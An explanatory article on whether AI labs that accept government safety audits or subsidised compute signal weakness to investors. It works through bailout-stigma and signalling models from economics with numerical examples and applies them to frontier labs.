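# Does accepting government safety audits or compute subsidies signal weakness to AI investors, and can refusing them restore funding?

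## What is the question, and what ideas does it rest on?

Governments sometimes offer firms money or services on terms that no private supplier would match. Accepting this help, even when it is free, can cost a firm more than the help is worth. Investors see who takes it, and if they think mostly troubled firms do, they will charge an accepting firm more for its next loan or pay less for its next shares. Economists call this effect stigma and have studied it mainly in banks.

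The usual example comes from the financial crisis of 2007–2009. When short-term funding for banks deteriorated in August 2007, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut the rate at its discount window, the standing facility through which it lends to banks, but many banks stayed away. In *The Federal Reserve's Balance Sheet*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2009) said banks feared that their borrowing, if it became known, "might lead market participants to infer weakness". *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2022) quotes this remark and presents a mathematical model in which accepting public funds worsens a firm's later terms and refusing them can improve those terms. The paper uses "bailout" broadly, for public offers of funds to firms that may be solvent.

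Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, could face the same worry. A government may ask to test a lab's models or require an outside auditor to inspect its safety practices. It may also offer cheap compute, the computing power used to train and run models. No known study measures whether investors value a lab less for accepting audits or subsidies, or more for refusing them. The case has to rest on theorems about simplified markets, measurements from other industries, and a small number of AI episodes that can be interpreted in more than one way.

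### Hidden quality

The theory starts from private information, which is what a firm knows about itself that investors do not. Economists call this information the firm's *type*. A bank's type might be the true value of the loans on its books.

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how private information affects a market. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a fair idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. A buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

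*Adverse selection* means that, at any single price, the people keenest to sell are the ones with the worse goods. Suppose three cars are worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 to their owners, and buyers value each car at $500 more than its owner does. All three should be sold. But buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay at most the average value to them, which is $4,500 if all three are for sale, and the owner of the best car will not sell at that price. Buyers can work this out, so they expect only the two cheaper cars to be for sale. Those are worth $3,500 to buyers on average, so the owner of the $4,000 car withdraws too. Only the worst car sells, for $2,500 at most.

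In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality of the cars for sale is then *p*/2, so the average car is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. Because that is less than *p* at any price, nobody buys, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

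Whether the market collapses depends on how widely quality varies compared with what buyers and sellers gain from trading. If buyers valued each of the three cars at $2,500 more than its owner did, the cars would be worth $6,500 to them on average, and all three would sell. Real markets also don't always behave as the theory predicts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains the work for which Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared that year's economics prize. It mentions a direct test on second-hand trucks that found no support for the theory. According to the Academy, one difficulty is that buyers and sellers find ways around the information problem, which hides the effect researchers are looking for.

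Companies raising money are in much the same position as the car owners. The Academy summarises an argument by Myers and Majluf (1984) that most firms in a new sector look alike to outsiders, so investors overvalue those with below-average prospects and undervalue those with above-average prospects. The overvalued firms are happy to issue shares, but the undervalued firms find shares an expensive way to pay for growth.

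Che and colleagues begin with a version of this in which a firm must sell an asset to fund a project, and only the firm knows what the asset is worth. For illustration, suppose asset values are spread evenly from zero to $100 million, and every project costs $20 million and returns $30 million on top of that. A firm will sell if the price plus the $30 million gain is at least the asset's value. Competing buyers pay the average value of the assets on offer. Both conditions hold at a price of $30 million, where firms with assets worth up to $60 million sell and invest. The sounder firms, whose assets are worth more than $60 million, do neither, though their projects are just as profitable.

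That is a partial *market freeze*. If the gain were only $15 million, the price would fall to $15 million, too little to pay for a $20 million project, and no firm would invest. A freeze, whether partial or total, gives a government a reason to make an offer.

### Signals, pooling and separating

When investors cannot tell a sound firm from a weak one, the sound firm has an interest in proving that it is sound. Simply claiming to be sound doesn't help, because a weak firm can make the same claim. An observable choice is a *signal* if others can infer from it which type of firm made it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that a choice can be a signal only if it is less burdensome for better types than for worse ones, because otherwise all types would make the same choice.

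Spence's example is schooling. Suppose half of all workers produce 1, the other half produce 2, and schooling does not make anyone more productive. The last assumption is unrealistic, but it isolates schooling's role as a signal. A unit of schooling costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\** by studying and 1 by not studying, so does not study if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and so studies as long as *y\** is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, the two groups choose differently and employers' expectations prove correct. Economists call this *separating*, meaning that different types make different choices and can be identified by them.

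In *pooling*, all types make the same choice, so the choice reveals nothing about anyone's type. This can also happen in the same job market. If employers ignore schooling and pay everyone the average, 1.5, nobody has a reason to study, and employers never see anything that would change their minds. Pooling can even be better for everybody. With a schooling threshold of 1.5, the more productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their schooling, less than the 1.5 they would have had if no one had signalled.

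The same workers with the same costs can end up in either outcome, depending on what employers expect, so the terms of an offer do not determine what accepting it will reveal. If a lab accepted a government's offer, investors' reaction would depend largely on what they already believe about labs that accept such offers.

### The rule behind the rest

A choice reveals type only if types differ in how often they make it.

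Imagine 100 labs that look identical to investors, 50 of them sound and 50 weak. If 40 weak labs and 10 sound ones accept some government offer, then 40 of the 50 accepting labs are weak. An investor who sees a lab accept should raise the probability that it is weak from 50% to 80%, and an investor who sees a lab refuse should lower it to 20%. If 30 of each kind accept, the probability stays at 50% either way. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

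odds that a lab is weak, given that it accepts = odds beforehand × (share of weak labs that accept ÷ share of sound labs that accept)

When the two shares are equal, the fraction is 1 and investors learn nothing from acceptance about whether a lab is sound. A law requiring every lab to accept would make the shares equal. If sound labs accept more often than weak ones, the fraction is below 1, so accepting is a good sign and refusing is a bad one.

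Labour economists have measured something very close to this. Employers who choose whom to dismiss tend to let weaker workers go, so a dismissal counts against a worker. A firm that closes dismisses everyone, so those dismissals don't count against its workers. Gibbons and Katz (1991), summarised by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, compared the two groups in a large sample of redundant workers. As the theory predicts, workers whose whole firm had closed did better in finding new jobs and in pay than otherwise similar workers whose employers had chosen whom to dismiss, a choice that depended on ability.

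### Four questions in one

This question contains four separate questions. Does accepting a safety audit make an AI lab look weak to investors, and does accepting a compute subsidy? Can a lab win investors back by refusing an audit, or by refusing a subsidy? There is no reason to expect the same answer to all four, because an audit produces information and a subsidy transfers resources.

Investors may learn about a lab both from its agreeing to an audit and from the result. If labs with something to hide tend to refuse, agreement is mildly good news even before the audit starts. A good result can then provide *certification*, which is direct confirmation of quality by a credible outside body. With a signal, investors must instead infer quality from what the lab chose to do. Certification depends heavily on the outside body's credibility. Akerlof made this point about schools, whose certificates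 help able students only if employers trust the schools that issue them.

Refusing an audit is harder to interpret. A lab might refuse to protect trade secrets or to save time, and neither reason reveals much about its safety. But where most labs agree to audits, refusal can still be strong evidence that a lab is unsafe. Suppose 48 of the 50 safe labs and 40 of the 50 unsafe ones agree. Investors then learn very little from agreement, since 45% of the labs that agree are unsafe, compared with 50% of all labs. But of the 12 labs that refuse, 10 are unsafe.

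A subsidy may come without any report on the lab, so investors see only that the lab accepted it and have to guess why. If struggling labs want subsidies more, accepting one makes a lab look weaker. But the lab also gains the money, so if the subsidy is large enough, its investors may still come out ahead.

Refusing a subsidy meets Spence's condition, at least on paper, because giving up money hurts a lab that is short of it more than a lab that has plenty. Dividends may work in a similar way. In many countries they are taxed more heavily than profits kept inside the firm, and one explanation for why firms pay them anyway, which the Academy credits to John and Williams (1985), is that only firms with good prospects can afford to. Monash Business School's *Paying over the odds* applies a simple version of this idea to bank rescues. A government offers $1 billion for a company's assets, companies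 whose assets are worth less than that accept, and investors conclude that a company that refused must have assets worth more.

### Weak in what sense?

The banks in Bernanke's speech feared looking short of funds. "Weakness" in an AI lab could also mean being short of funds, having models that are behind its rivals', or having unsafe models or practices.

Lagging in capability is a kind of weakness that investors can partly see for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share prospectus of the lab that makes the Claude models, describes a disappointing third quarter in 2026, when revenue grew 45% in three months. Prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4% on the news. Mowshowitz attributes the small drop to people already knowing that its models had struggled for a time against competitors. When investors already know about a lab's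 weakness, they have less to learn from its response to a government offer.

Investors also ask about safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewer asks an analyst what reports of AI models "going rogue" mean for people who buy the company's shares. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down what the company would be willing to give up for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic may have expected some investors to count caution against it, and the same decision could make a lab look both safer and less profitable.

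So a choice can reveal one kind of weakness without revealing another. Spence allowed for this in a footnote, where he noted that a signal may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another, which is why a qualification can impress one employer and not the next. Investors might learn something about a lab's safety from its agreeing to an audit, but nothing about its finances. If the lab takes subsidised compute, they might learn about its finances but not its safety. Even a leading lab could need the subsidy, because staying at the front of the field is so expensive.

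How investors interpret audits and subsidies matters to a lab only if it will need more money from them. Frontier labs raise money from private investors, business partners and now the stock market. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and in November it sold shares to the public at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Labs return to investors mainly to pay for compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists $630 billion in compute contracts, 70% of which the company cannot cancel, against $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the public offering.

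## Why does accepting a bailout mark a bank as weak?

Stigma matters only to a firm that will need more money later, so a model of it needs at least two rounds of funding. Che and colleagues use two. Their results are theorems, and some depend on the model's simplifications.

### The set-up

Every firm in the model owns two units of an asset and can sell one in each of two periods. For a bank, the asset might be a bundle of mortgages. Both units have the same value, θ, which is between 0 and 1. This value is the firm's type, and only the firm knows it. In each period the firm can also invest in a project that costs *I* and pays back *I* plus a gain of *S*, which is the same for every firm. But firms have no cash, and they can't borrow against the project because lenders can't seize its returns. A firm that wants to invest therefore has to sell a unit of its asset. Che and colleagues note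 that the sale can also represent a loan secured by the asset.

As in the earlier example, a firm sells if the price *p* covers the cost of the project and *p* plus the gain *S* is at least θ.

In period 1 the government offers to buy one unit from any firm at a price *p*<sub>g</sub>, which is higher than private buyers would pay without a bailout. Private buyers also make offers, and each firm then sells to the government, sells privately or sells nothing. In period 2 only private buyers make offers, and competition among them means that they break even on average.

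In period 2, buyers know which firms took the bailout, but they can't tell firms that sold privately in period 1 from firms that sold nothing. Che and colleagues think this is realistic, since many financial assets are sold privately, while the names of bailout recipients tend to become public. In August 2007, for instance, the *Financial Times* reported that Deutsche Bank had borrowed at the discount window.

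The model leaves out moral hazard, the danger that firms take bigger risks because they expect a rescue. Its firms can't change the quality of their assets.

### The market without a bailout

Suppose there is no government offer, and let θ<sub>0</sub> be the value of the best asset that anyone sells. Then

θ<sub>0</sub> − *S* = E[θ | θ ≤ θ<sub>0</sub>]

The left side is the lowest price at which the owner of that asset will sell. The right side is what competing buyers will pay, which is the average value of the assets for sale.

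If every value between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average value up to θ<sub>0</sub> is θ<sub>0</sub>/2, and the equation gives θ<sub>0</sub> = 2*S*. In their worked example, Che and colleagues set *S* at 0.25 and *I* at 0.1. Then θ<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and the price is 0.25, which is enough to pay for the project. Only the half of firms with worse assets sell and invest.

Buyers learn nothing between periods 1 and 2, so period 2 repeats period 1. In each period, 50 out of every 100 firms invest.

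### How a bailout helps when there is only one round

In *Overcoming Adverse Selection*, Tirole (2011) analysed what a bailout does when firms raise money only once. If the government offers 0.4 for an asset, any firm whose asset is worth up to 0.65 would like to sell, since it gets the 0.4 plus the project's gain of 0.25. Private buyers could not have paid 0.4 on their own, because these assets are worth only 0.325 on average.

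But suppose the firms with assets worth less than 0.15 sell to the government. The other assets for sale are worth between 0.15 and 0.65, or 0.4 on average, so private buyers can pay 0.4 and break even. If private buyers paid more, the weakest firms would sell to them instead of to the government, and the average would drop. If they paid less, nobody would sell to them. By buying the worst assets, the government raises the price of the rest, and 65 of every 100 firms invest instead of 50.

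The assets the government buys are worth 0.075 on average, so it loses 0.325 on each. During the financial crisis, some officials hoped such purchases might turn a profit, because firms desperate for cash were selling assets for less than they were worth. Tirole argues that market prices already reflect that willingness to sell cheaply, and shows that a government that succeeds in reviving a market loses money.

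A small purchase can also restart a market that has frozen completely. In the earlier example of such a freeze, assets were worth up to $100 million, and projects cost $20 million and brought a gain of $15 million. If the government buys the assets worth less than $5 million, then by Tirole's formula private buyers will pay $20 million for assets worth between $5 million and $35 million, which is just enough to fund the projects.

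In *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*, Philippon and Skreta (2012) studied firms that borrow instead of selling assets and reached similar conclusions. They found that no programme can attract only the soundest firms. With asset sales, this is because any price that tempts a firm with an asset worth 0.6 will tempt a firm with an asset worth 0.1 even more.

Philippon and Skreta also found that the size of a programme is largely irrelevant. Suppose the government bought every asset worth less than 0.15 and also half of those worth between 0.15 and 0.65. It would deal with 40 firms in every 100 instead of 15. But the assets left for private buyers would still be worth 0.4 on average, as would the extra ones the government bought, so its total loss would not change.

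Under any of these programmes, the government buys assets that are worth less on average than those private buyers get. Che and colleagues prove this as Theorem 1 in the October 2023 version of their paper. Accepting the bailout is therefore bad news about a firm even in a single round. But this doesn't harm the firm, because every seller gets 0.4 and the model ends before anyone can act on the news.

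### What changes when firms come back for more

If the same firms sought funding again in period 2, after behaving in period 1 as they do in Tirole's model, buyers would know that every bailout recipient had an asset worth less than 0.15. They would pay recipients 0.075, the average value of those assets, which does not cover the project's cost of 0.1. They would pay everyone else 0.4.

No firm would accept the bailout on those terms. It could get the same 0.4 in period 1 by selling privately, and then another 0.4 in period 2. But if all the weak firms sold privately, private buyers could no longer afford to pay 0.4 in period 1. As weak firms switch to private buyers, the average quality of what those buyers get goes down, and the price goes down with it. This stops when a firm that sells in both periods gets the same total either way:

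bailout price + recipients' later price = private price now + non-recipients' later price

The stigma is the gap between the two later prices. Banks that accept a bailout get the lower price in period 2, so the government has to pay more than private buyers do in period 1, or no bank would accept.

### Short-lived stimulation

The equation covers firms that sell twice. Che and colleagues find two ways that firms with somewhat better assets may sell only once. The firms may refuse the bailout and sell in period 2 on good terms, which is called delayed stimulation. Or they may take the bailout and then stay out of the period 2 market, so the stimulation is short-lived.

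To calculate the numbers for short-lived stimulation, suppose the government offers 0.4, and let *c* be the value of the best asset whose owner sells in both periods.

- After taking the bailout, the owner of an asset worth *c* must be indifferent between selling the other unit and keeping it. Recipients' later price must therefore be *c* − 0.25.
- Firms that sell privately get the same price in both periods, because only firms with assets worth *c* or less do so, and buyers know this. By the equation above, twice that price must equal 0.4 plus the recipients' later price.
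- Buyers break even, so each price equals the average value of the assets they are buying.

More than one value of *c* satisfies these conditions, including 0.45. At that value, bailout recipients get 0.20 in period 2, while firms that sell privately get 0.30 in each period. Firms with assets worth up to 0.45 sell twice, and three-quarters of them begin by taking the bailout. Firms with assets worth between 0.45 and 0.65 take the bailout but sell nothing in period 2. Firms with assets worth more than 0.65 never sell.

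The table shows why no firm would want to do otherwise. Each total includes the money from sales, the gains from projects and the value of any units the firm keeps.

| What the firm does | Asset worth 0.2 | Asset worth 0.6 | Asset worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bailout, then sells at 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Sells privately at 0.30 in both periods | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Takes the bailout, then sells nothing | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
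| Waits, then sells at 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Never sells | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

A firm with an asset worth 0.6 takes the bailout because 0.4 and a project are worth more to it than the asset. In period 2, buyers would offer it only 0.20 for an asset worth 0.6 because they can't tell it from weaker recipients. Even with the gain from the project, selling would bring it only 0.45, so it keeps the asset and goes without the project.

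Its absence is also why the price is so low. Recipients' assets are worth 0.33 on average, slightly more than the 0.30 of firms that sell privately, so recipients as a whole are not especially weak. But the recipients that return to the market in period 2 have assets worth only 0.20 on average, because the sounder ones have stayed away. In this outcome, a firm is hurt by taking the bailout and then asking investors for money again.

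A buyer could try to bring the sounder recipients back by offering more than 0.20, but would then have to pay the higher price for all the weak recipients' assets too, and would lose money.

Stigma also lowers the price for firms that never took the bailout. If there were only one round, private sellers would get 0.4, the same as the government pays, but here they get 0.30. The discount of 0.10 equals the stigma they avoid, because weak firms keep switching to private buyers until the lower price cancels the benefit of avoiding stigma. Che and colleagues describe this as stigma spreading from recipients to private sellers.

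They also write that private prices fall below the no-bailout level for all assets in both periods. Their own equations contradict this at an offer of 0.4, where private sellers get 0.30 but would have got 0.25 without a bailout. The average price in period 2 does fall, from 0.25 to 0.225, because most of the firms selling then are bailout recipients, which get 0.20.

The number of firms that invest in period 2 also falls, from 50 in every 100 to 45. Theorem 3 shows that whenever stimulation is short-lived, the second-period market is smaller than if the government had done nothing. The bailout still increases total investment in this example. For every 100 firms, 65 invest in period 1 and 45 in period 2, which makes 110 projects, compared with 100 without the bailout.

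Che and colleagues warn against reading the withdrawal too literally, since a real bank would more likely cut back on some projects than stop raising money altogether. The result also depends on the market having at least partly worked before the bailout. If no firm could have raised money without the bailout, it produces a form of delayed stimulation but no short-lived stimulation.

### Why a generous offer prevents this

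With *S* at 1/4 and *I* at 1/10, short-lived stimulation is possible only if the government offers less than 0.603, a figure Che and colleagues found by working through this example. Theorem 3 also gives a general ceiling, 2θ<sub>0</sub> − E[θ | θ ≤ θ<sub>0</sub>], which is 0.75 here. Short-lived stimulation is impossible at or above the ceiling, but an offer below the ceiling doesn't guarantee that it is possible.

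There is a limit because short-lived stimulation depends on weak firms hiding among the strong ones. At an offer of 0.4, about 46 of every 100 firms do not take the bailout. About 35 of these have assets worth more than 0.65, and the other 11 are weak firms that sold privately in period 1. A buyer in period 2 who wants the strong firms' assets would have to offer more than 0.4 to attract any of them, and the weak firms would take that offer too. The buyer would lose slightly more on the weak firms than it gained on the strong ones.

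As the government's offer rises, fewer weak firms sell privately. Eventually, so few of the firms without a bailout are weak that private buyers can profit from bidding high. Sound firms can then do better by refusing the bailout and waiting for a high bid, so short-lived stimulation can no longer occur.

Delayed stimulation is also possible below 0.603, so the same offer can lead to either outcome. If buyers expect sound firms to take the bailout and withdraw, they bid low in period 2, and sound firms do better to stay away. If buyers expect sound firms to hold out, they bid high, which makes holding out profitable. Buyers' expectations prove correct in both cases, as employers' do in Spence's job market.

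### Other explanations of stigma

Stigma can also come from a bank's choice between borrowing from another bank and borrowing from the discount window. According to the Richmond Fed, banks borrow from each other daily, mainly to meet reserve requirements or avoid overnight overdrafts. *Over-the-Counter Loans, Adverse Selection, and Stigma in the Interbank Market* (Ennis and Weinberg, 2010) models a bank that wants such a loan and has to find a willing lender and negotiate the terms. Whether the bank can repay depends on the quality of its assets. Outside investors who may later buy those assets can't observe their quality, but they can learn something about it from how the bank borrowed. In Che and colleagues' summary of the result, banks with good assets borrow from other banks and those with bad assets go to the discount window, so investors pay less for the assets of a bank that has used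 the window.

This would explain why a bank might turn down the cheaper loan. Ennis and Weinberg point out that some banks, both in their model and in the data, borrow from other banks at higher rates than the discount window's. Suppose a bank needs $500 million overnight, and another bank will lend it the money at one percentage point above the window's rate. The extra interest is about $14,000. If the bank plans to sell $1 billion of assets the following week, and news that it had used the window would lower their price by 0.1%, it would lose $1 million by taking the cheaper loan. This can happen even if the public loan isn't generous, as long as sound banks can borrow elsewhere.

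*Predatory trading, Stigma and the Fed's Term Auction Facility* (La'O, 2014) suggests that borrowing might reveal a shortage of cash, besides low asset quality. Predatory traders profit by trading against a firm that they think will soon have to sell. If they learn that a bank is borrowing, they can push it towards insolvency. A distressed bank may therefore put off borrowing and run shorter of cash than it otherwise would.

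La'O shows that accepting public money can count in a bank's favour. During the crisis the Federal Reserve also lent through the Term Auction Facility, where banks bid against each other for loans. Winning an auction revealed that a bank needed cash, but also that it was strong enough to outbid others, which gave it some protection from predators. La'O argues that the same auction does harm in normal times, because it separates the relatively strong banks from the weakest, which predators can then pick out.

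Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, asked why banks avoided the discount window but took part actively in the auctions, which had the same borrowing requirements. They attributed the difference to timing, since the window paid out immediately while banks in the auctions had to wait. Banks sorted themselves between the two, and the window ended up with the greater stigma. A bank that needs money today has little choice about where to get it, so investors have more reason to worry about a bank that uses the window than about one that can wait for an auction.

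## When can refusing a bailout restore a firm's funding?

A *holdout* is a firm that refuses a bailout and sells nothing privately, which leaves it without money for its first project. A firm will do this only if investors later pay it enough to make up for the wait. This happens in *delayed stimulation*, where the government's offer attracts most of the weak firms. The firms that refuse are therefore mostly sound, so investors pay them more.

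These results are theorems about the simplified market that Che and colleagues study. The numbers are solutions to their equations for particular cases, not measurements.

### Refusing an offer of 0.65

Suppose again that asset values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each project costs 0.1 and brings a gain of 0.25. Without a bailout, the half of firms with the worst assets sell at 0.25 in each period. Now the government offers 0.65, which is too generous to allow short-lived stimulation. The table shows one *equilibrium*, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

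| Firms in every 100 | Asset values | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 to 0.5 | Take the bailout at 0.65 | Sell at 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | Sell privately at 0.25 | Sell at 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Refuse and wait | Sell at 0.65 |
| 10 | Above 0.9 | Sell nothing | Sell nothing |

Buyers in period 2 offer one price to recipients and another to everyone else. Recipients' assets are worth 0.25 on average, and buyers who pay 0.25 for them break even. The other sellers are five weak firms, whose assets are also worth 0.25 on average, and 40 holdouts, whose assets average 0.70. Buyers break even on this group too:

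(5 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.70) ÷ 45 = 0.65

A buyer who bid more to attract the soundest firms would lose money. At a price of 0.70, for example, the assets on offer would be worth only about 0.68 on average.

The earlier condition for firms that sell twice must also hold:

p<sub>g</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(recipient) = p<sub>1</sub>(market) + p<sub>2</sub>(non-recipient)

0.65 + 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.65

A weak firm could copy the holdouts and wait to sell at 0.65, but it would give up one sale and one project. If its asset is worth 0.2, taking the bailout and selling again at 0.25 leaves it with 1.40, including the gains from two projects, while waiting leaves it with 1.10. A firm whose asset is worth 0.7 does better by waiting, which leaves it with 1.60 instead of 1.40. Refusing therefore meets Spence's condition for a signal, because it hurts weaker firms more.

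The five weak firms that sell privately look like holdouts in period 2, because nobody sees their first sale. If fewer weak firms sold privately, buyers would bid more than 0.65 for non-recipients' assets, and other weak firms would switch from the bailout to private sales. If more did, the price would fall below 0.65, and the holdouts would do better to take the bailout and stay out of the market in period 2.

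The later price for non-recipients must therefore equal the government's offer. A holdout sells one unit at 0.65, and so does a sound firm that takes the bailout and then stays out. If their assets are worth 0.7, each ends up with 1.60. Che and colleagues' proof shows that sound firms do equally well whether they take a bailout or refuse it, although the paper suggests that firms gain more by refusing.

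### What does refusing restore?

In this equilibrium, 50 of every 100 firms sell in period 1 and 90 sell in period 2. That makes 140 sales and 140 projects, compared with 100 without a bailout.

All the extra investment comes in period 2. In period 1, the same 50 firms sell as would have sold without the programme, but 45 of them now sell to the government. At the time, the programme would seem only to have pushed out private buyers. Che and colleagues point out that a standard measure of stress in lending between banks did not fall after the Federal Reserve introduced its emergency lending programmes. They suggest that a slow start like this need not mean failure. But a failed programme would look the same at first, so a weak early response is poor evidence either way.

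The same offer can lead to different timing of sales. In another equilibrium at 0.65, firms with assets between 0.5 and 0.7 take the bailout and stay out of period 2, while only those between 0.7 and 0.9 refuse it and wait until period 2 to sell. Seventy firms then sell in each period, again for a total of 140 sales.

A completely secret bailout would achieve the same total. If nobody could find out who had sold to the government, firms would not fear stigma, and all 90 with assets worth up to 0.9 would sell in period 1. Buyers would have learned nothing by period 2, so the market would return to its usual 50 sales at 0.25. Che and colleagues prove that delayed stimulation always produces the same total investment as a secret bailout at the same price.

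So refusing a bailout "restores" funding only in a limited sense. Without the government's offer, the owner of an asset worth 0.7 could not have raised money, because they would not have sold it for 0.25. Turning down the offer persuades buyers to pay 0.65. Funding still falls short of the ideal, in which every firm could sell in both periods and there would be 200 projects instead of 140.

Recipients still suffer stigma. In period 2 they get a price of 0.25, while other firms get 0.65. This gap of 0.40 is wider than the 0.10 gap in the earlier example of short-lived stimulation because holdouts have pushed up the price for non-recipients. But recipients would have got the same 0.25 if the government had done nothing.

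The effect is clearest when the market has frozen completely. In the earlier example, assets are worth up to $100 million, and projects cost $20 million and bring a gain of $15 million. Suppose the government offers $30 million. Firms with assets worth less than $15 million accept, and then can't raise money in period 2 because buyers know their assets are poor. Firms with assets worth between $15 million and $45 million refuse. Their assets are worth $30 million on average, so buyers in period 2 pay $30 million and these firms can invest, which no firm could do before the offer.

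### What a firm needs in order to gain by refusing

Four conditions have to hold.

- Investors must be able to see who took the offer. If recipients' names stay secret, buyers in period 2 offer a holdout only 0.25, the same as everyone else.
- The offer must be generous enough for most weak firms to take it. At 0.65, 45 of the 50 weak firms accept, and only a ninth of the non-recipients that sell in period 2 are weak. At 0.4, the corresponding equilibrium has about 32 of the 50 accepting, and more than half of the non-recipients that sell later are weak.
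- The firm must need money again later, and have something worthwhile to spend it on, because its reward is a better price in the next round.
- The firm must be able to last until then without the money it turned down.

The offer must be generous because a firm proves more by refusing a good offer than a poor one. Every firm would refuse an offer below 0.25, the price in the private market, so investors would learn nothing from a refusal.

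Generous offers also go against a long-standing rule of central banking. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot advised central banks to lend at rates above the market's, so that banks would stop borrowing from them once a crisis had passed. Che and colleagues cite the economist Gary Gorton's point that stigma was not a serious problem in Bagehot's Britain because the system concealed who had borrowed.

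### The same offer can lead to either outcome

Only delayed stimulation is possible at an offer of 0.65, but short-lived stimulation is also possible at 0.4. The table compares one equilibrium of each kind, using the earlier example for short-lived stimulation. A firm's final total includes sales, gains from projects and any asset it keeps.

| Government offers 0.4 | Short-lived | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
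| Firms in every 100 investing in period 1 | 65 | 50 |
| Firms in every 100 investing in period 2 | 45 | 65 |
| Later price for recipients | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Later price for non-recipients | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Final total, asset worth 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Final total, asset worth 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Both columns have the same firms and the same offer, and differ only in what buyers expect. In the delayed outcome, buyers expect firms with assets between 0.5 and 0.65 to hold out. Those firms will sell for 0.4, and there are enough of them for buyers to break even.

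A single firm can't move the market from one outcome to the other, so refusing a bailout helps only if investors already take refusal as a sign of strength. Suppose buyers expect short-lived stimulation, and a firm with an asset worth 0.6 refuses the bailout, hoping for a better price. Buyers offer 0.30, but the firm needs at least 0.35 for a sale to be worthwhile. It funds neither project and ends up with 1.20, less than the 1.25 it could have had by accepting.

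The last two rows of the table show who gains when investors do believe this. The firm with the asset worth 0.6 gets 1.25 in both outcomes, because it sells one unit at 0.4 and keeps the other. The weak firm is better off when sound firms hold out, because some weak firms sell privately and pass for holdouts in period 2. Bailout recipients benefit too, since their total has to match what the weak firms that sell privately get.

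Beliefs matter less when the market has frozen completely, because Che and colleagues find only one equilibrium for each offer in that case.

### If investors can see every sale

In the model, investors can't see private sales, but real firms often announce that they have raised money. In a 2018 version of the paper, Che and colleagues assumed that buyers in period 2 can see every sale and its price.

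Waiting is then a sign of quality even if there is no bailout. Weak firms are more eager to sell early, so buyers pay less in period 2 to firms that have already sold. Che and colleagues call this "early sales stigma". This stigma can deter so many firms from selling that the period 1 market freezes. It also makes the effect of refusing a bailout harder to isolate, because a firm that puts off raising money looks stronger too.

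The example again uses evenly spread asset values and a project cost of 0.1, but a gain of one-third. Without a bailout, no firm sells in period 1, and 67 in every 100 sell in period 2 at 0.33. If the government offers 0.45, there is an equilibrium in which, of every 100 firms, the 30 with the worst assets accept and later sell their other unit at 0.15. The next 67 refuse and later sell at 0.63.

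Here a sound firm does better by refusing. If its asset is worth 0.7, it ends up with 1.67 when it refuses, compared with 1.48 when it takes the bailout and then stays out of the market. Refusing is worth more because weak firms can no longer sell privately in period 1 and then pass for holdouts in period 2. How much a firm can gain by refusing therefore depends on what else investors can see.

The result still depends on buyers' expectations. In another equilibrium at 0.45, buyers think so poorly of bailout recipients that they won't pay them enough to fund a project. Only about 12 firms accept, so refusing impresses buyers less, and holdouts get 0.45 instead of 0.63.

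A lower offer may have no effect. In this example, no firm accepts less than 0.30, even though such offers can be up to three times the cost of a project, because each firm fears what buyers would conclude if it accepted. Once the offer reaches 0.30, total projects can jump from 67 to about 107 for every 100 firms. A government that raised its offer gradually might see no response for a long time and give up just before the programme began to work.

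### Secrecy, cost and the number of programmes

Both routes lead to the same total investment, so a government might choose between them on cost, but in the 0.65 example they cost the same. Under delayed stimulation, the government buys 45 assets worth 0.25 on average and loses an average of 0.40 on each, for a total loss of 18. If it bought in secret from all 90 willing firms, whose assets are worth 0.45 on average, it would lose an average of 0.20 on each, which is also 18 in total.

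The firms receive that money, so society doesn't lose it, but raising it through taxes discourages useful activity. Che and colleagues assume that this costs society an extra λ dollars for each dollar of public money. The bailout in the example brings 40 extra projects, each with a gain of 0.25, for a total benefit of 10. It is better than doing nothing if 18 × λ is less than 10, so λ must be below about 0.56.

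Their Theorem 5 gives the best policy. The government should keep raising its offer until, for the soundest firm that sells,

(1 + λ)*S* = λ × *F*(θ) ÷ *f*(θ)

Here *F*(θ) is the share of firms with assets worth θ or less, and *f*(θ) measures how common assets worth exactly θ are. The left side is the benefit of funding one more project. The right side reflects the cost of raising the price to attract one more firm, since the government must also pay the higher price to all the weaker firms. When asset values are spread evenly, *F*(θ) ÷ *f*(θ) is simply θ, and the best offer is *S*/λ, or 0.25/λ in the example. The government should offer 0.50 if raising a dollar wastes 50 cents, and do nothing if it wastes a dollar or more.

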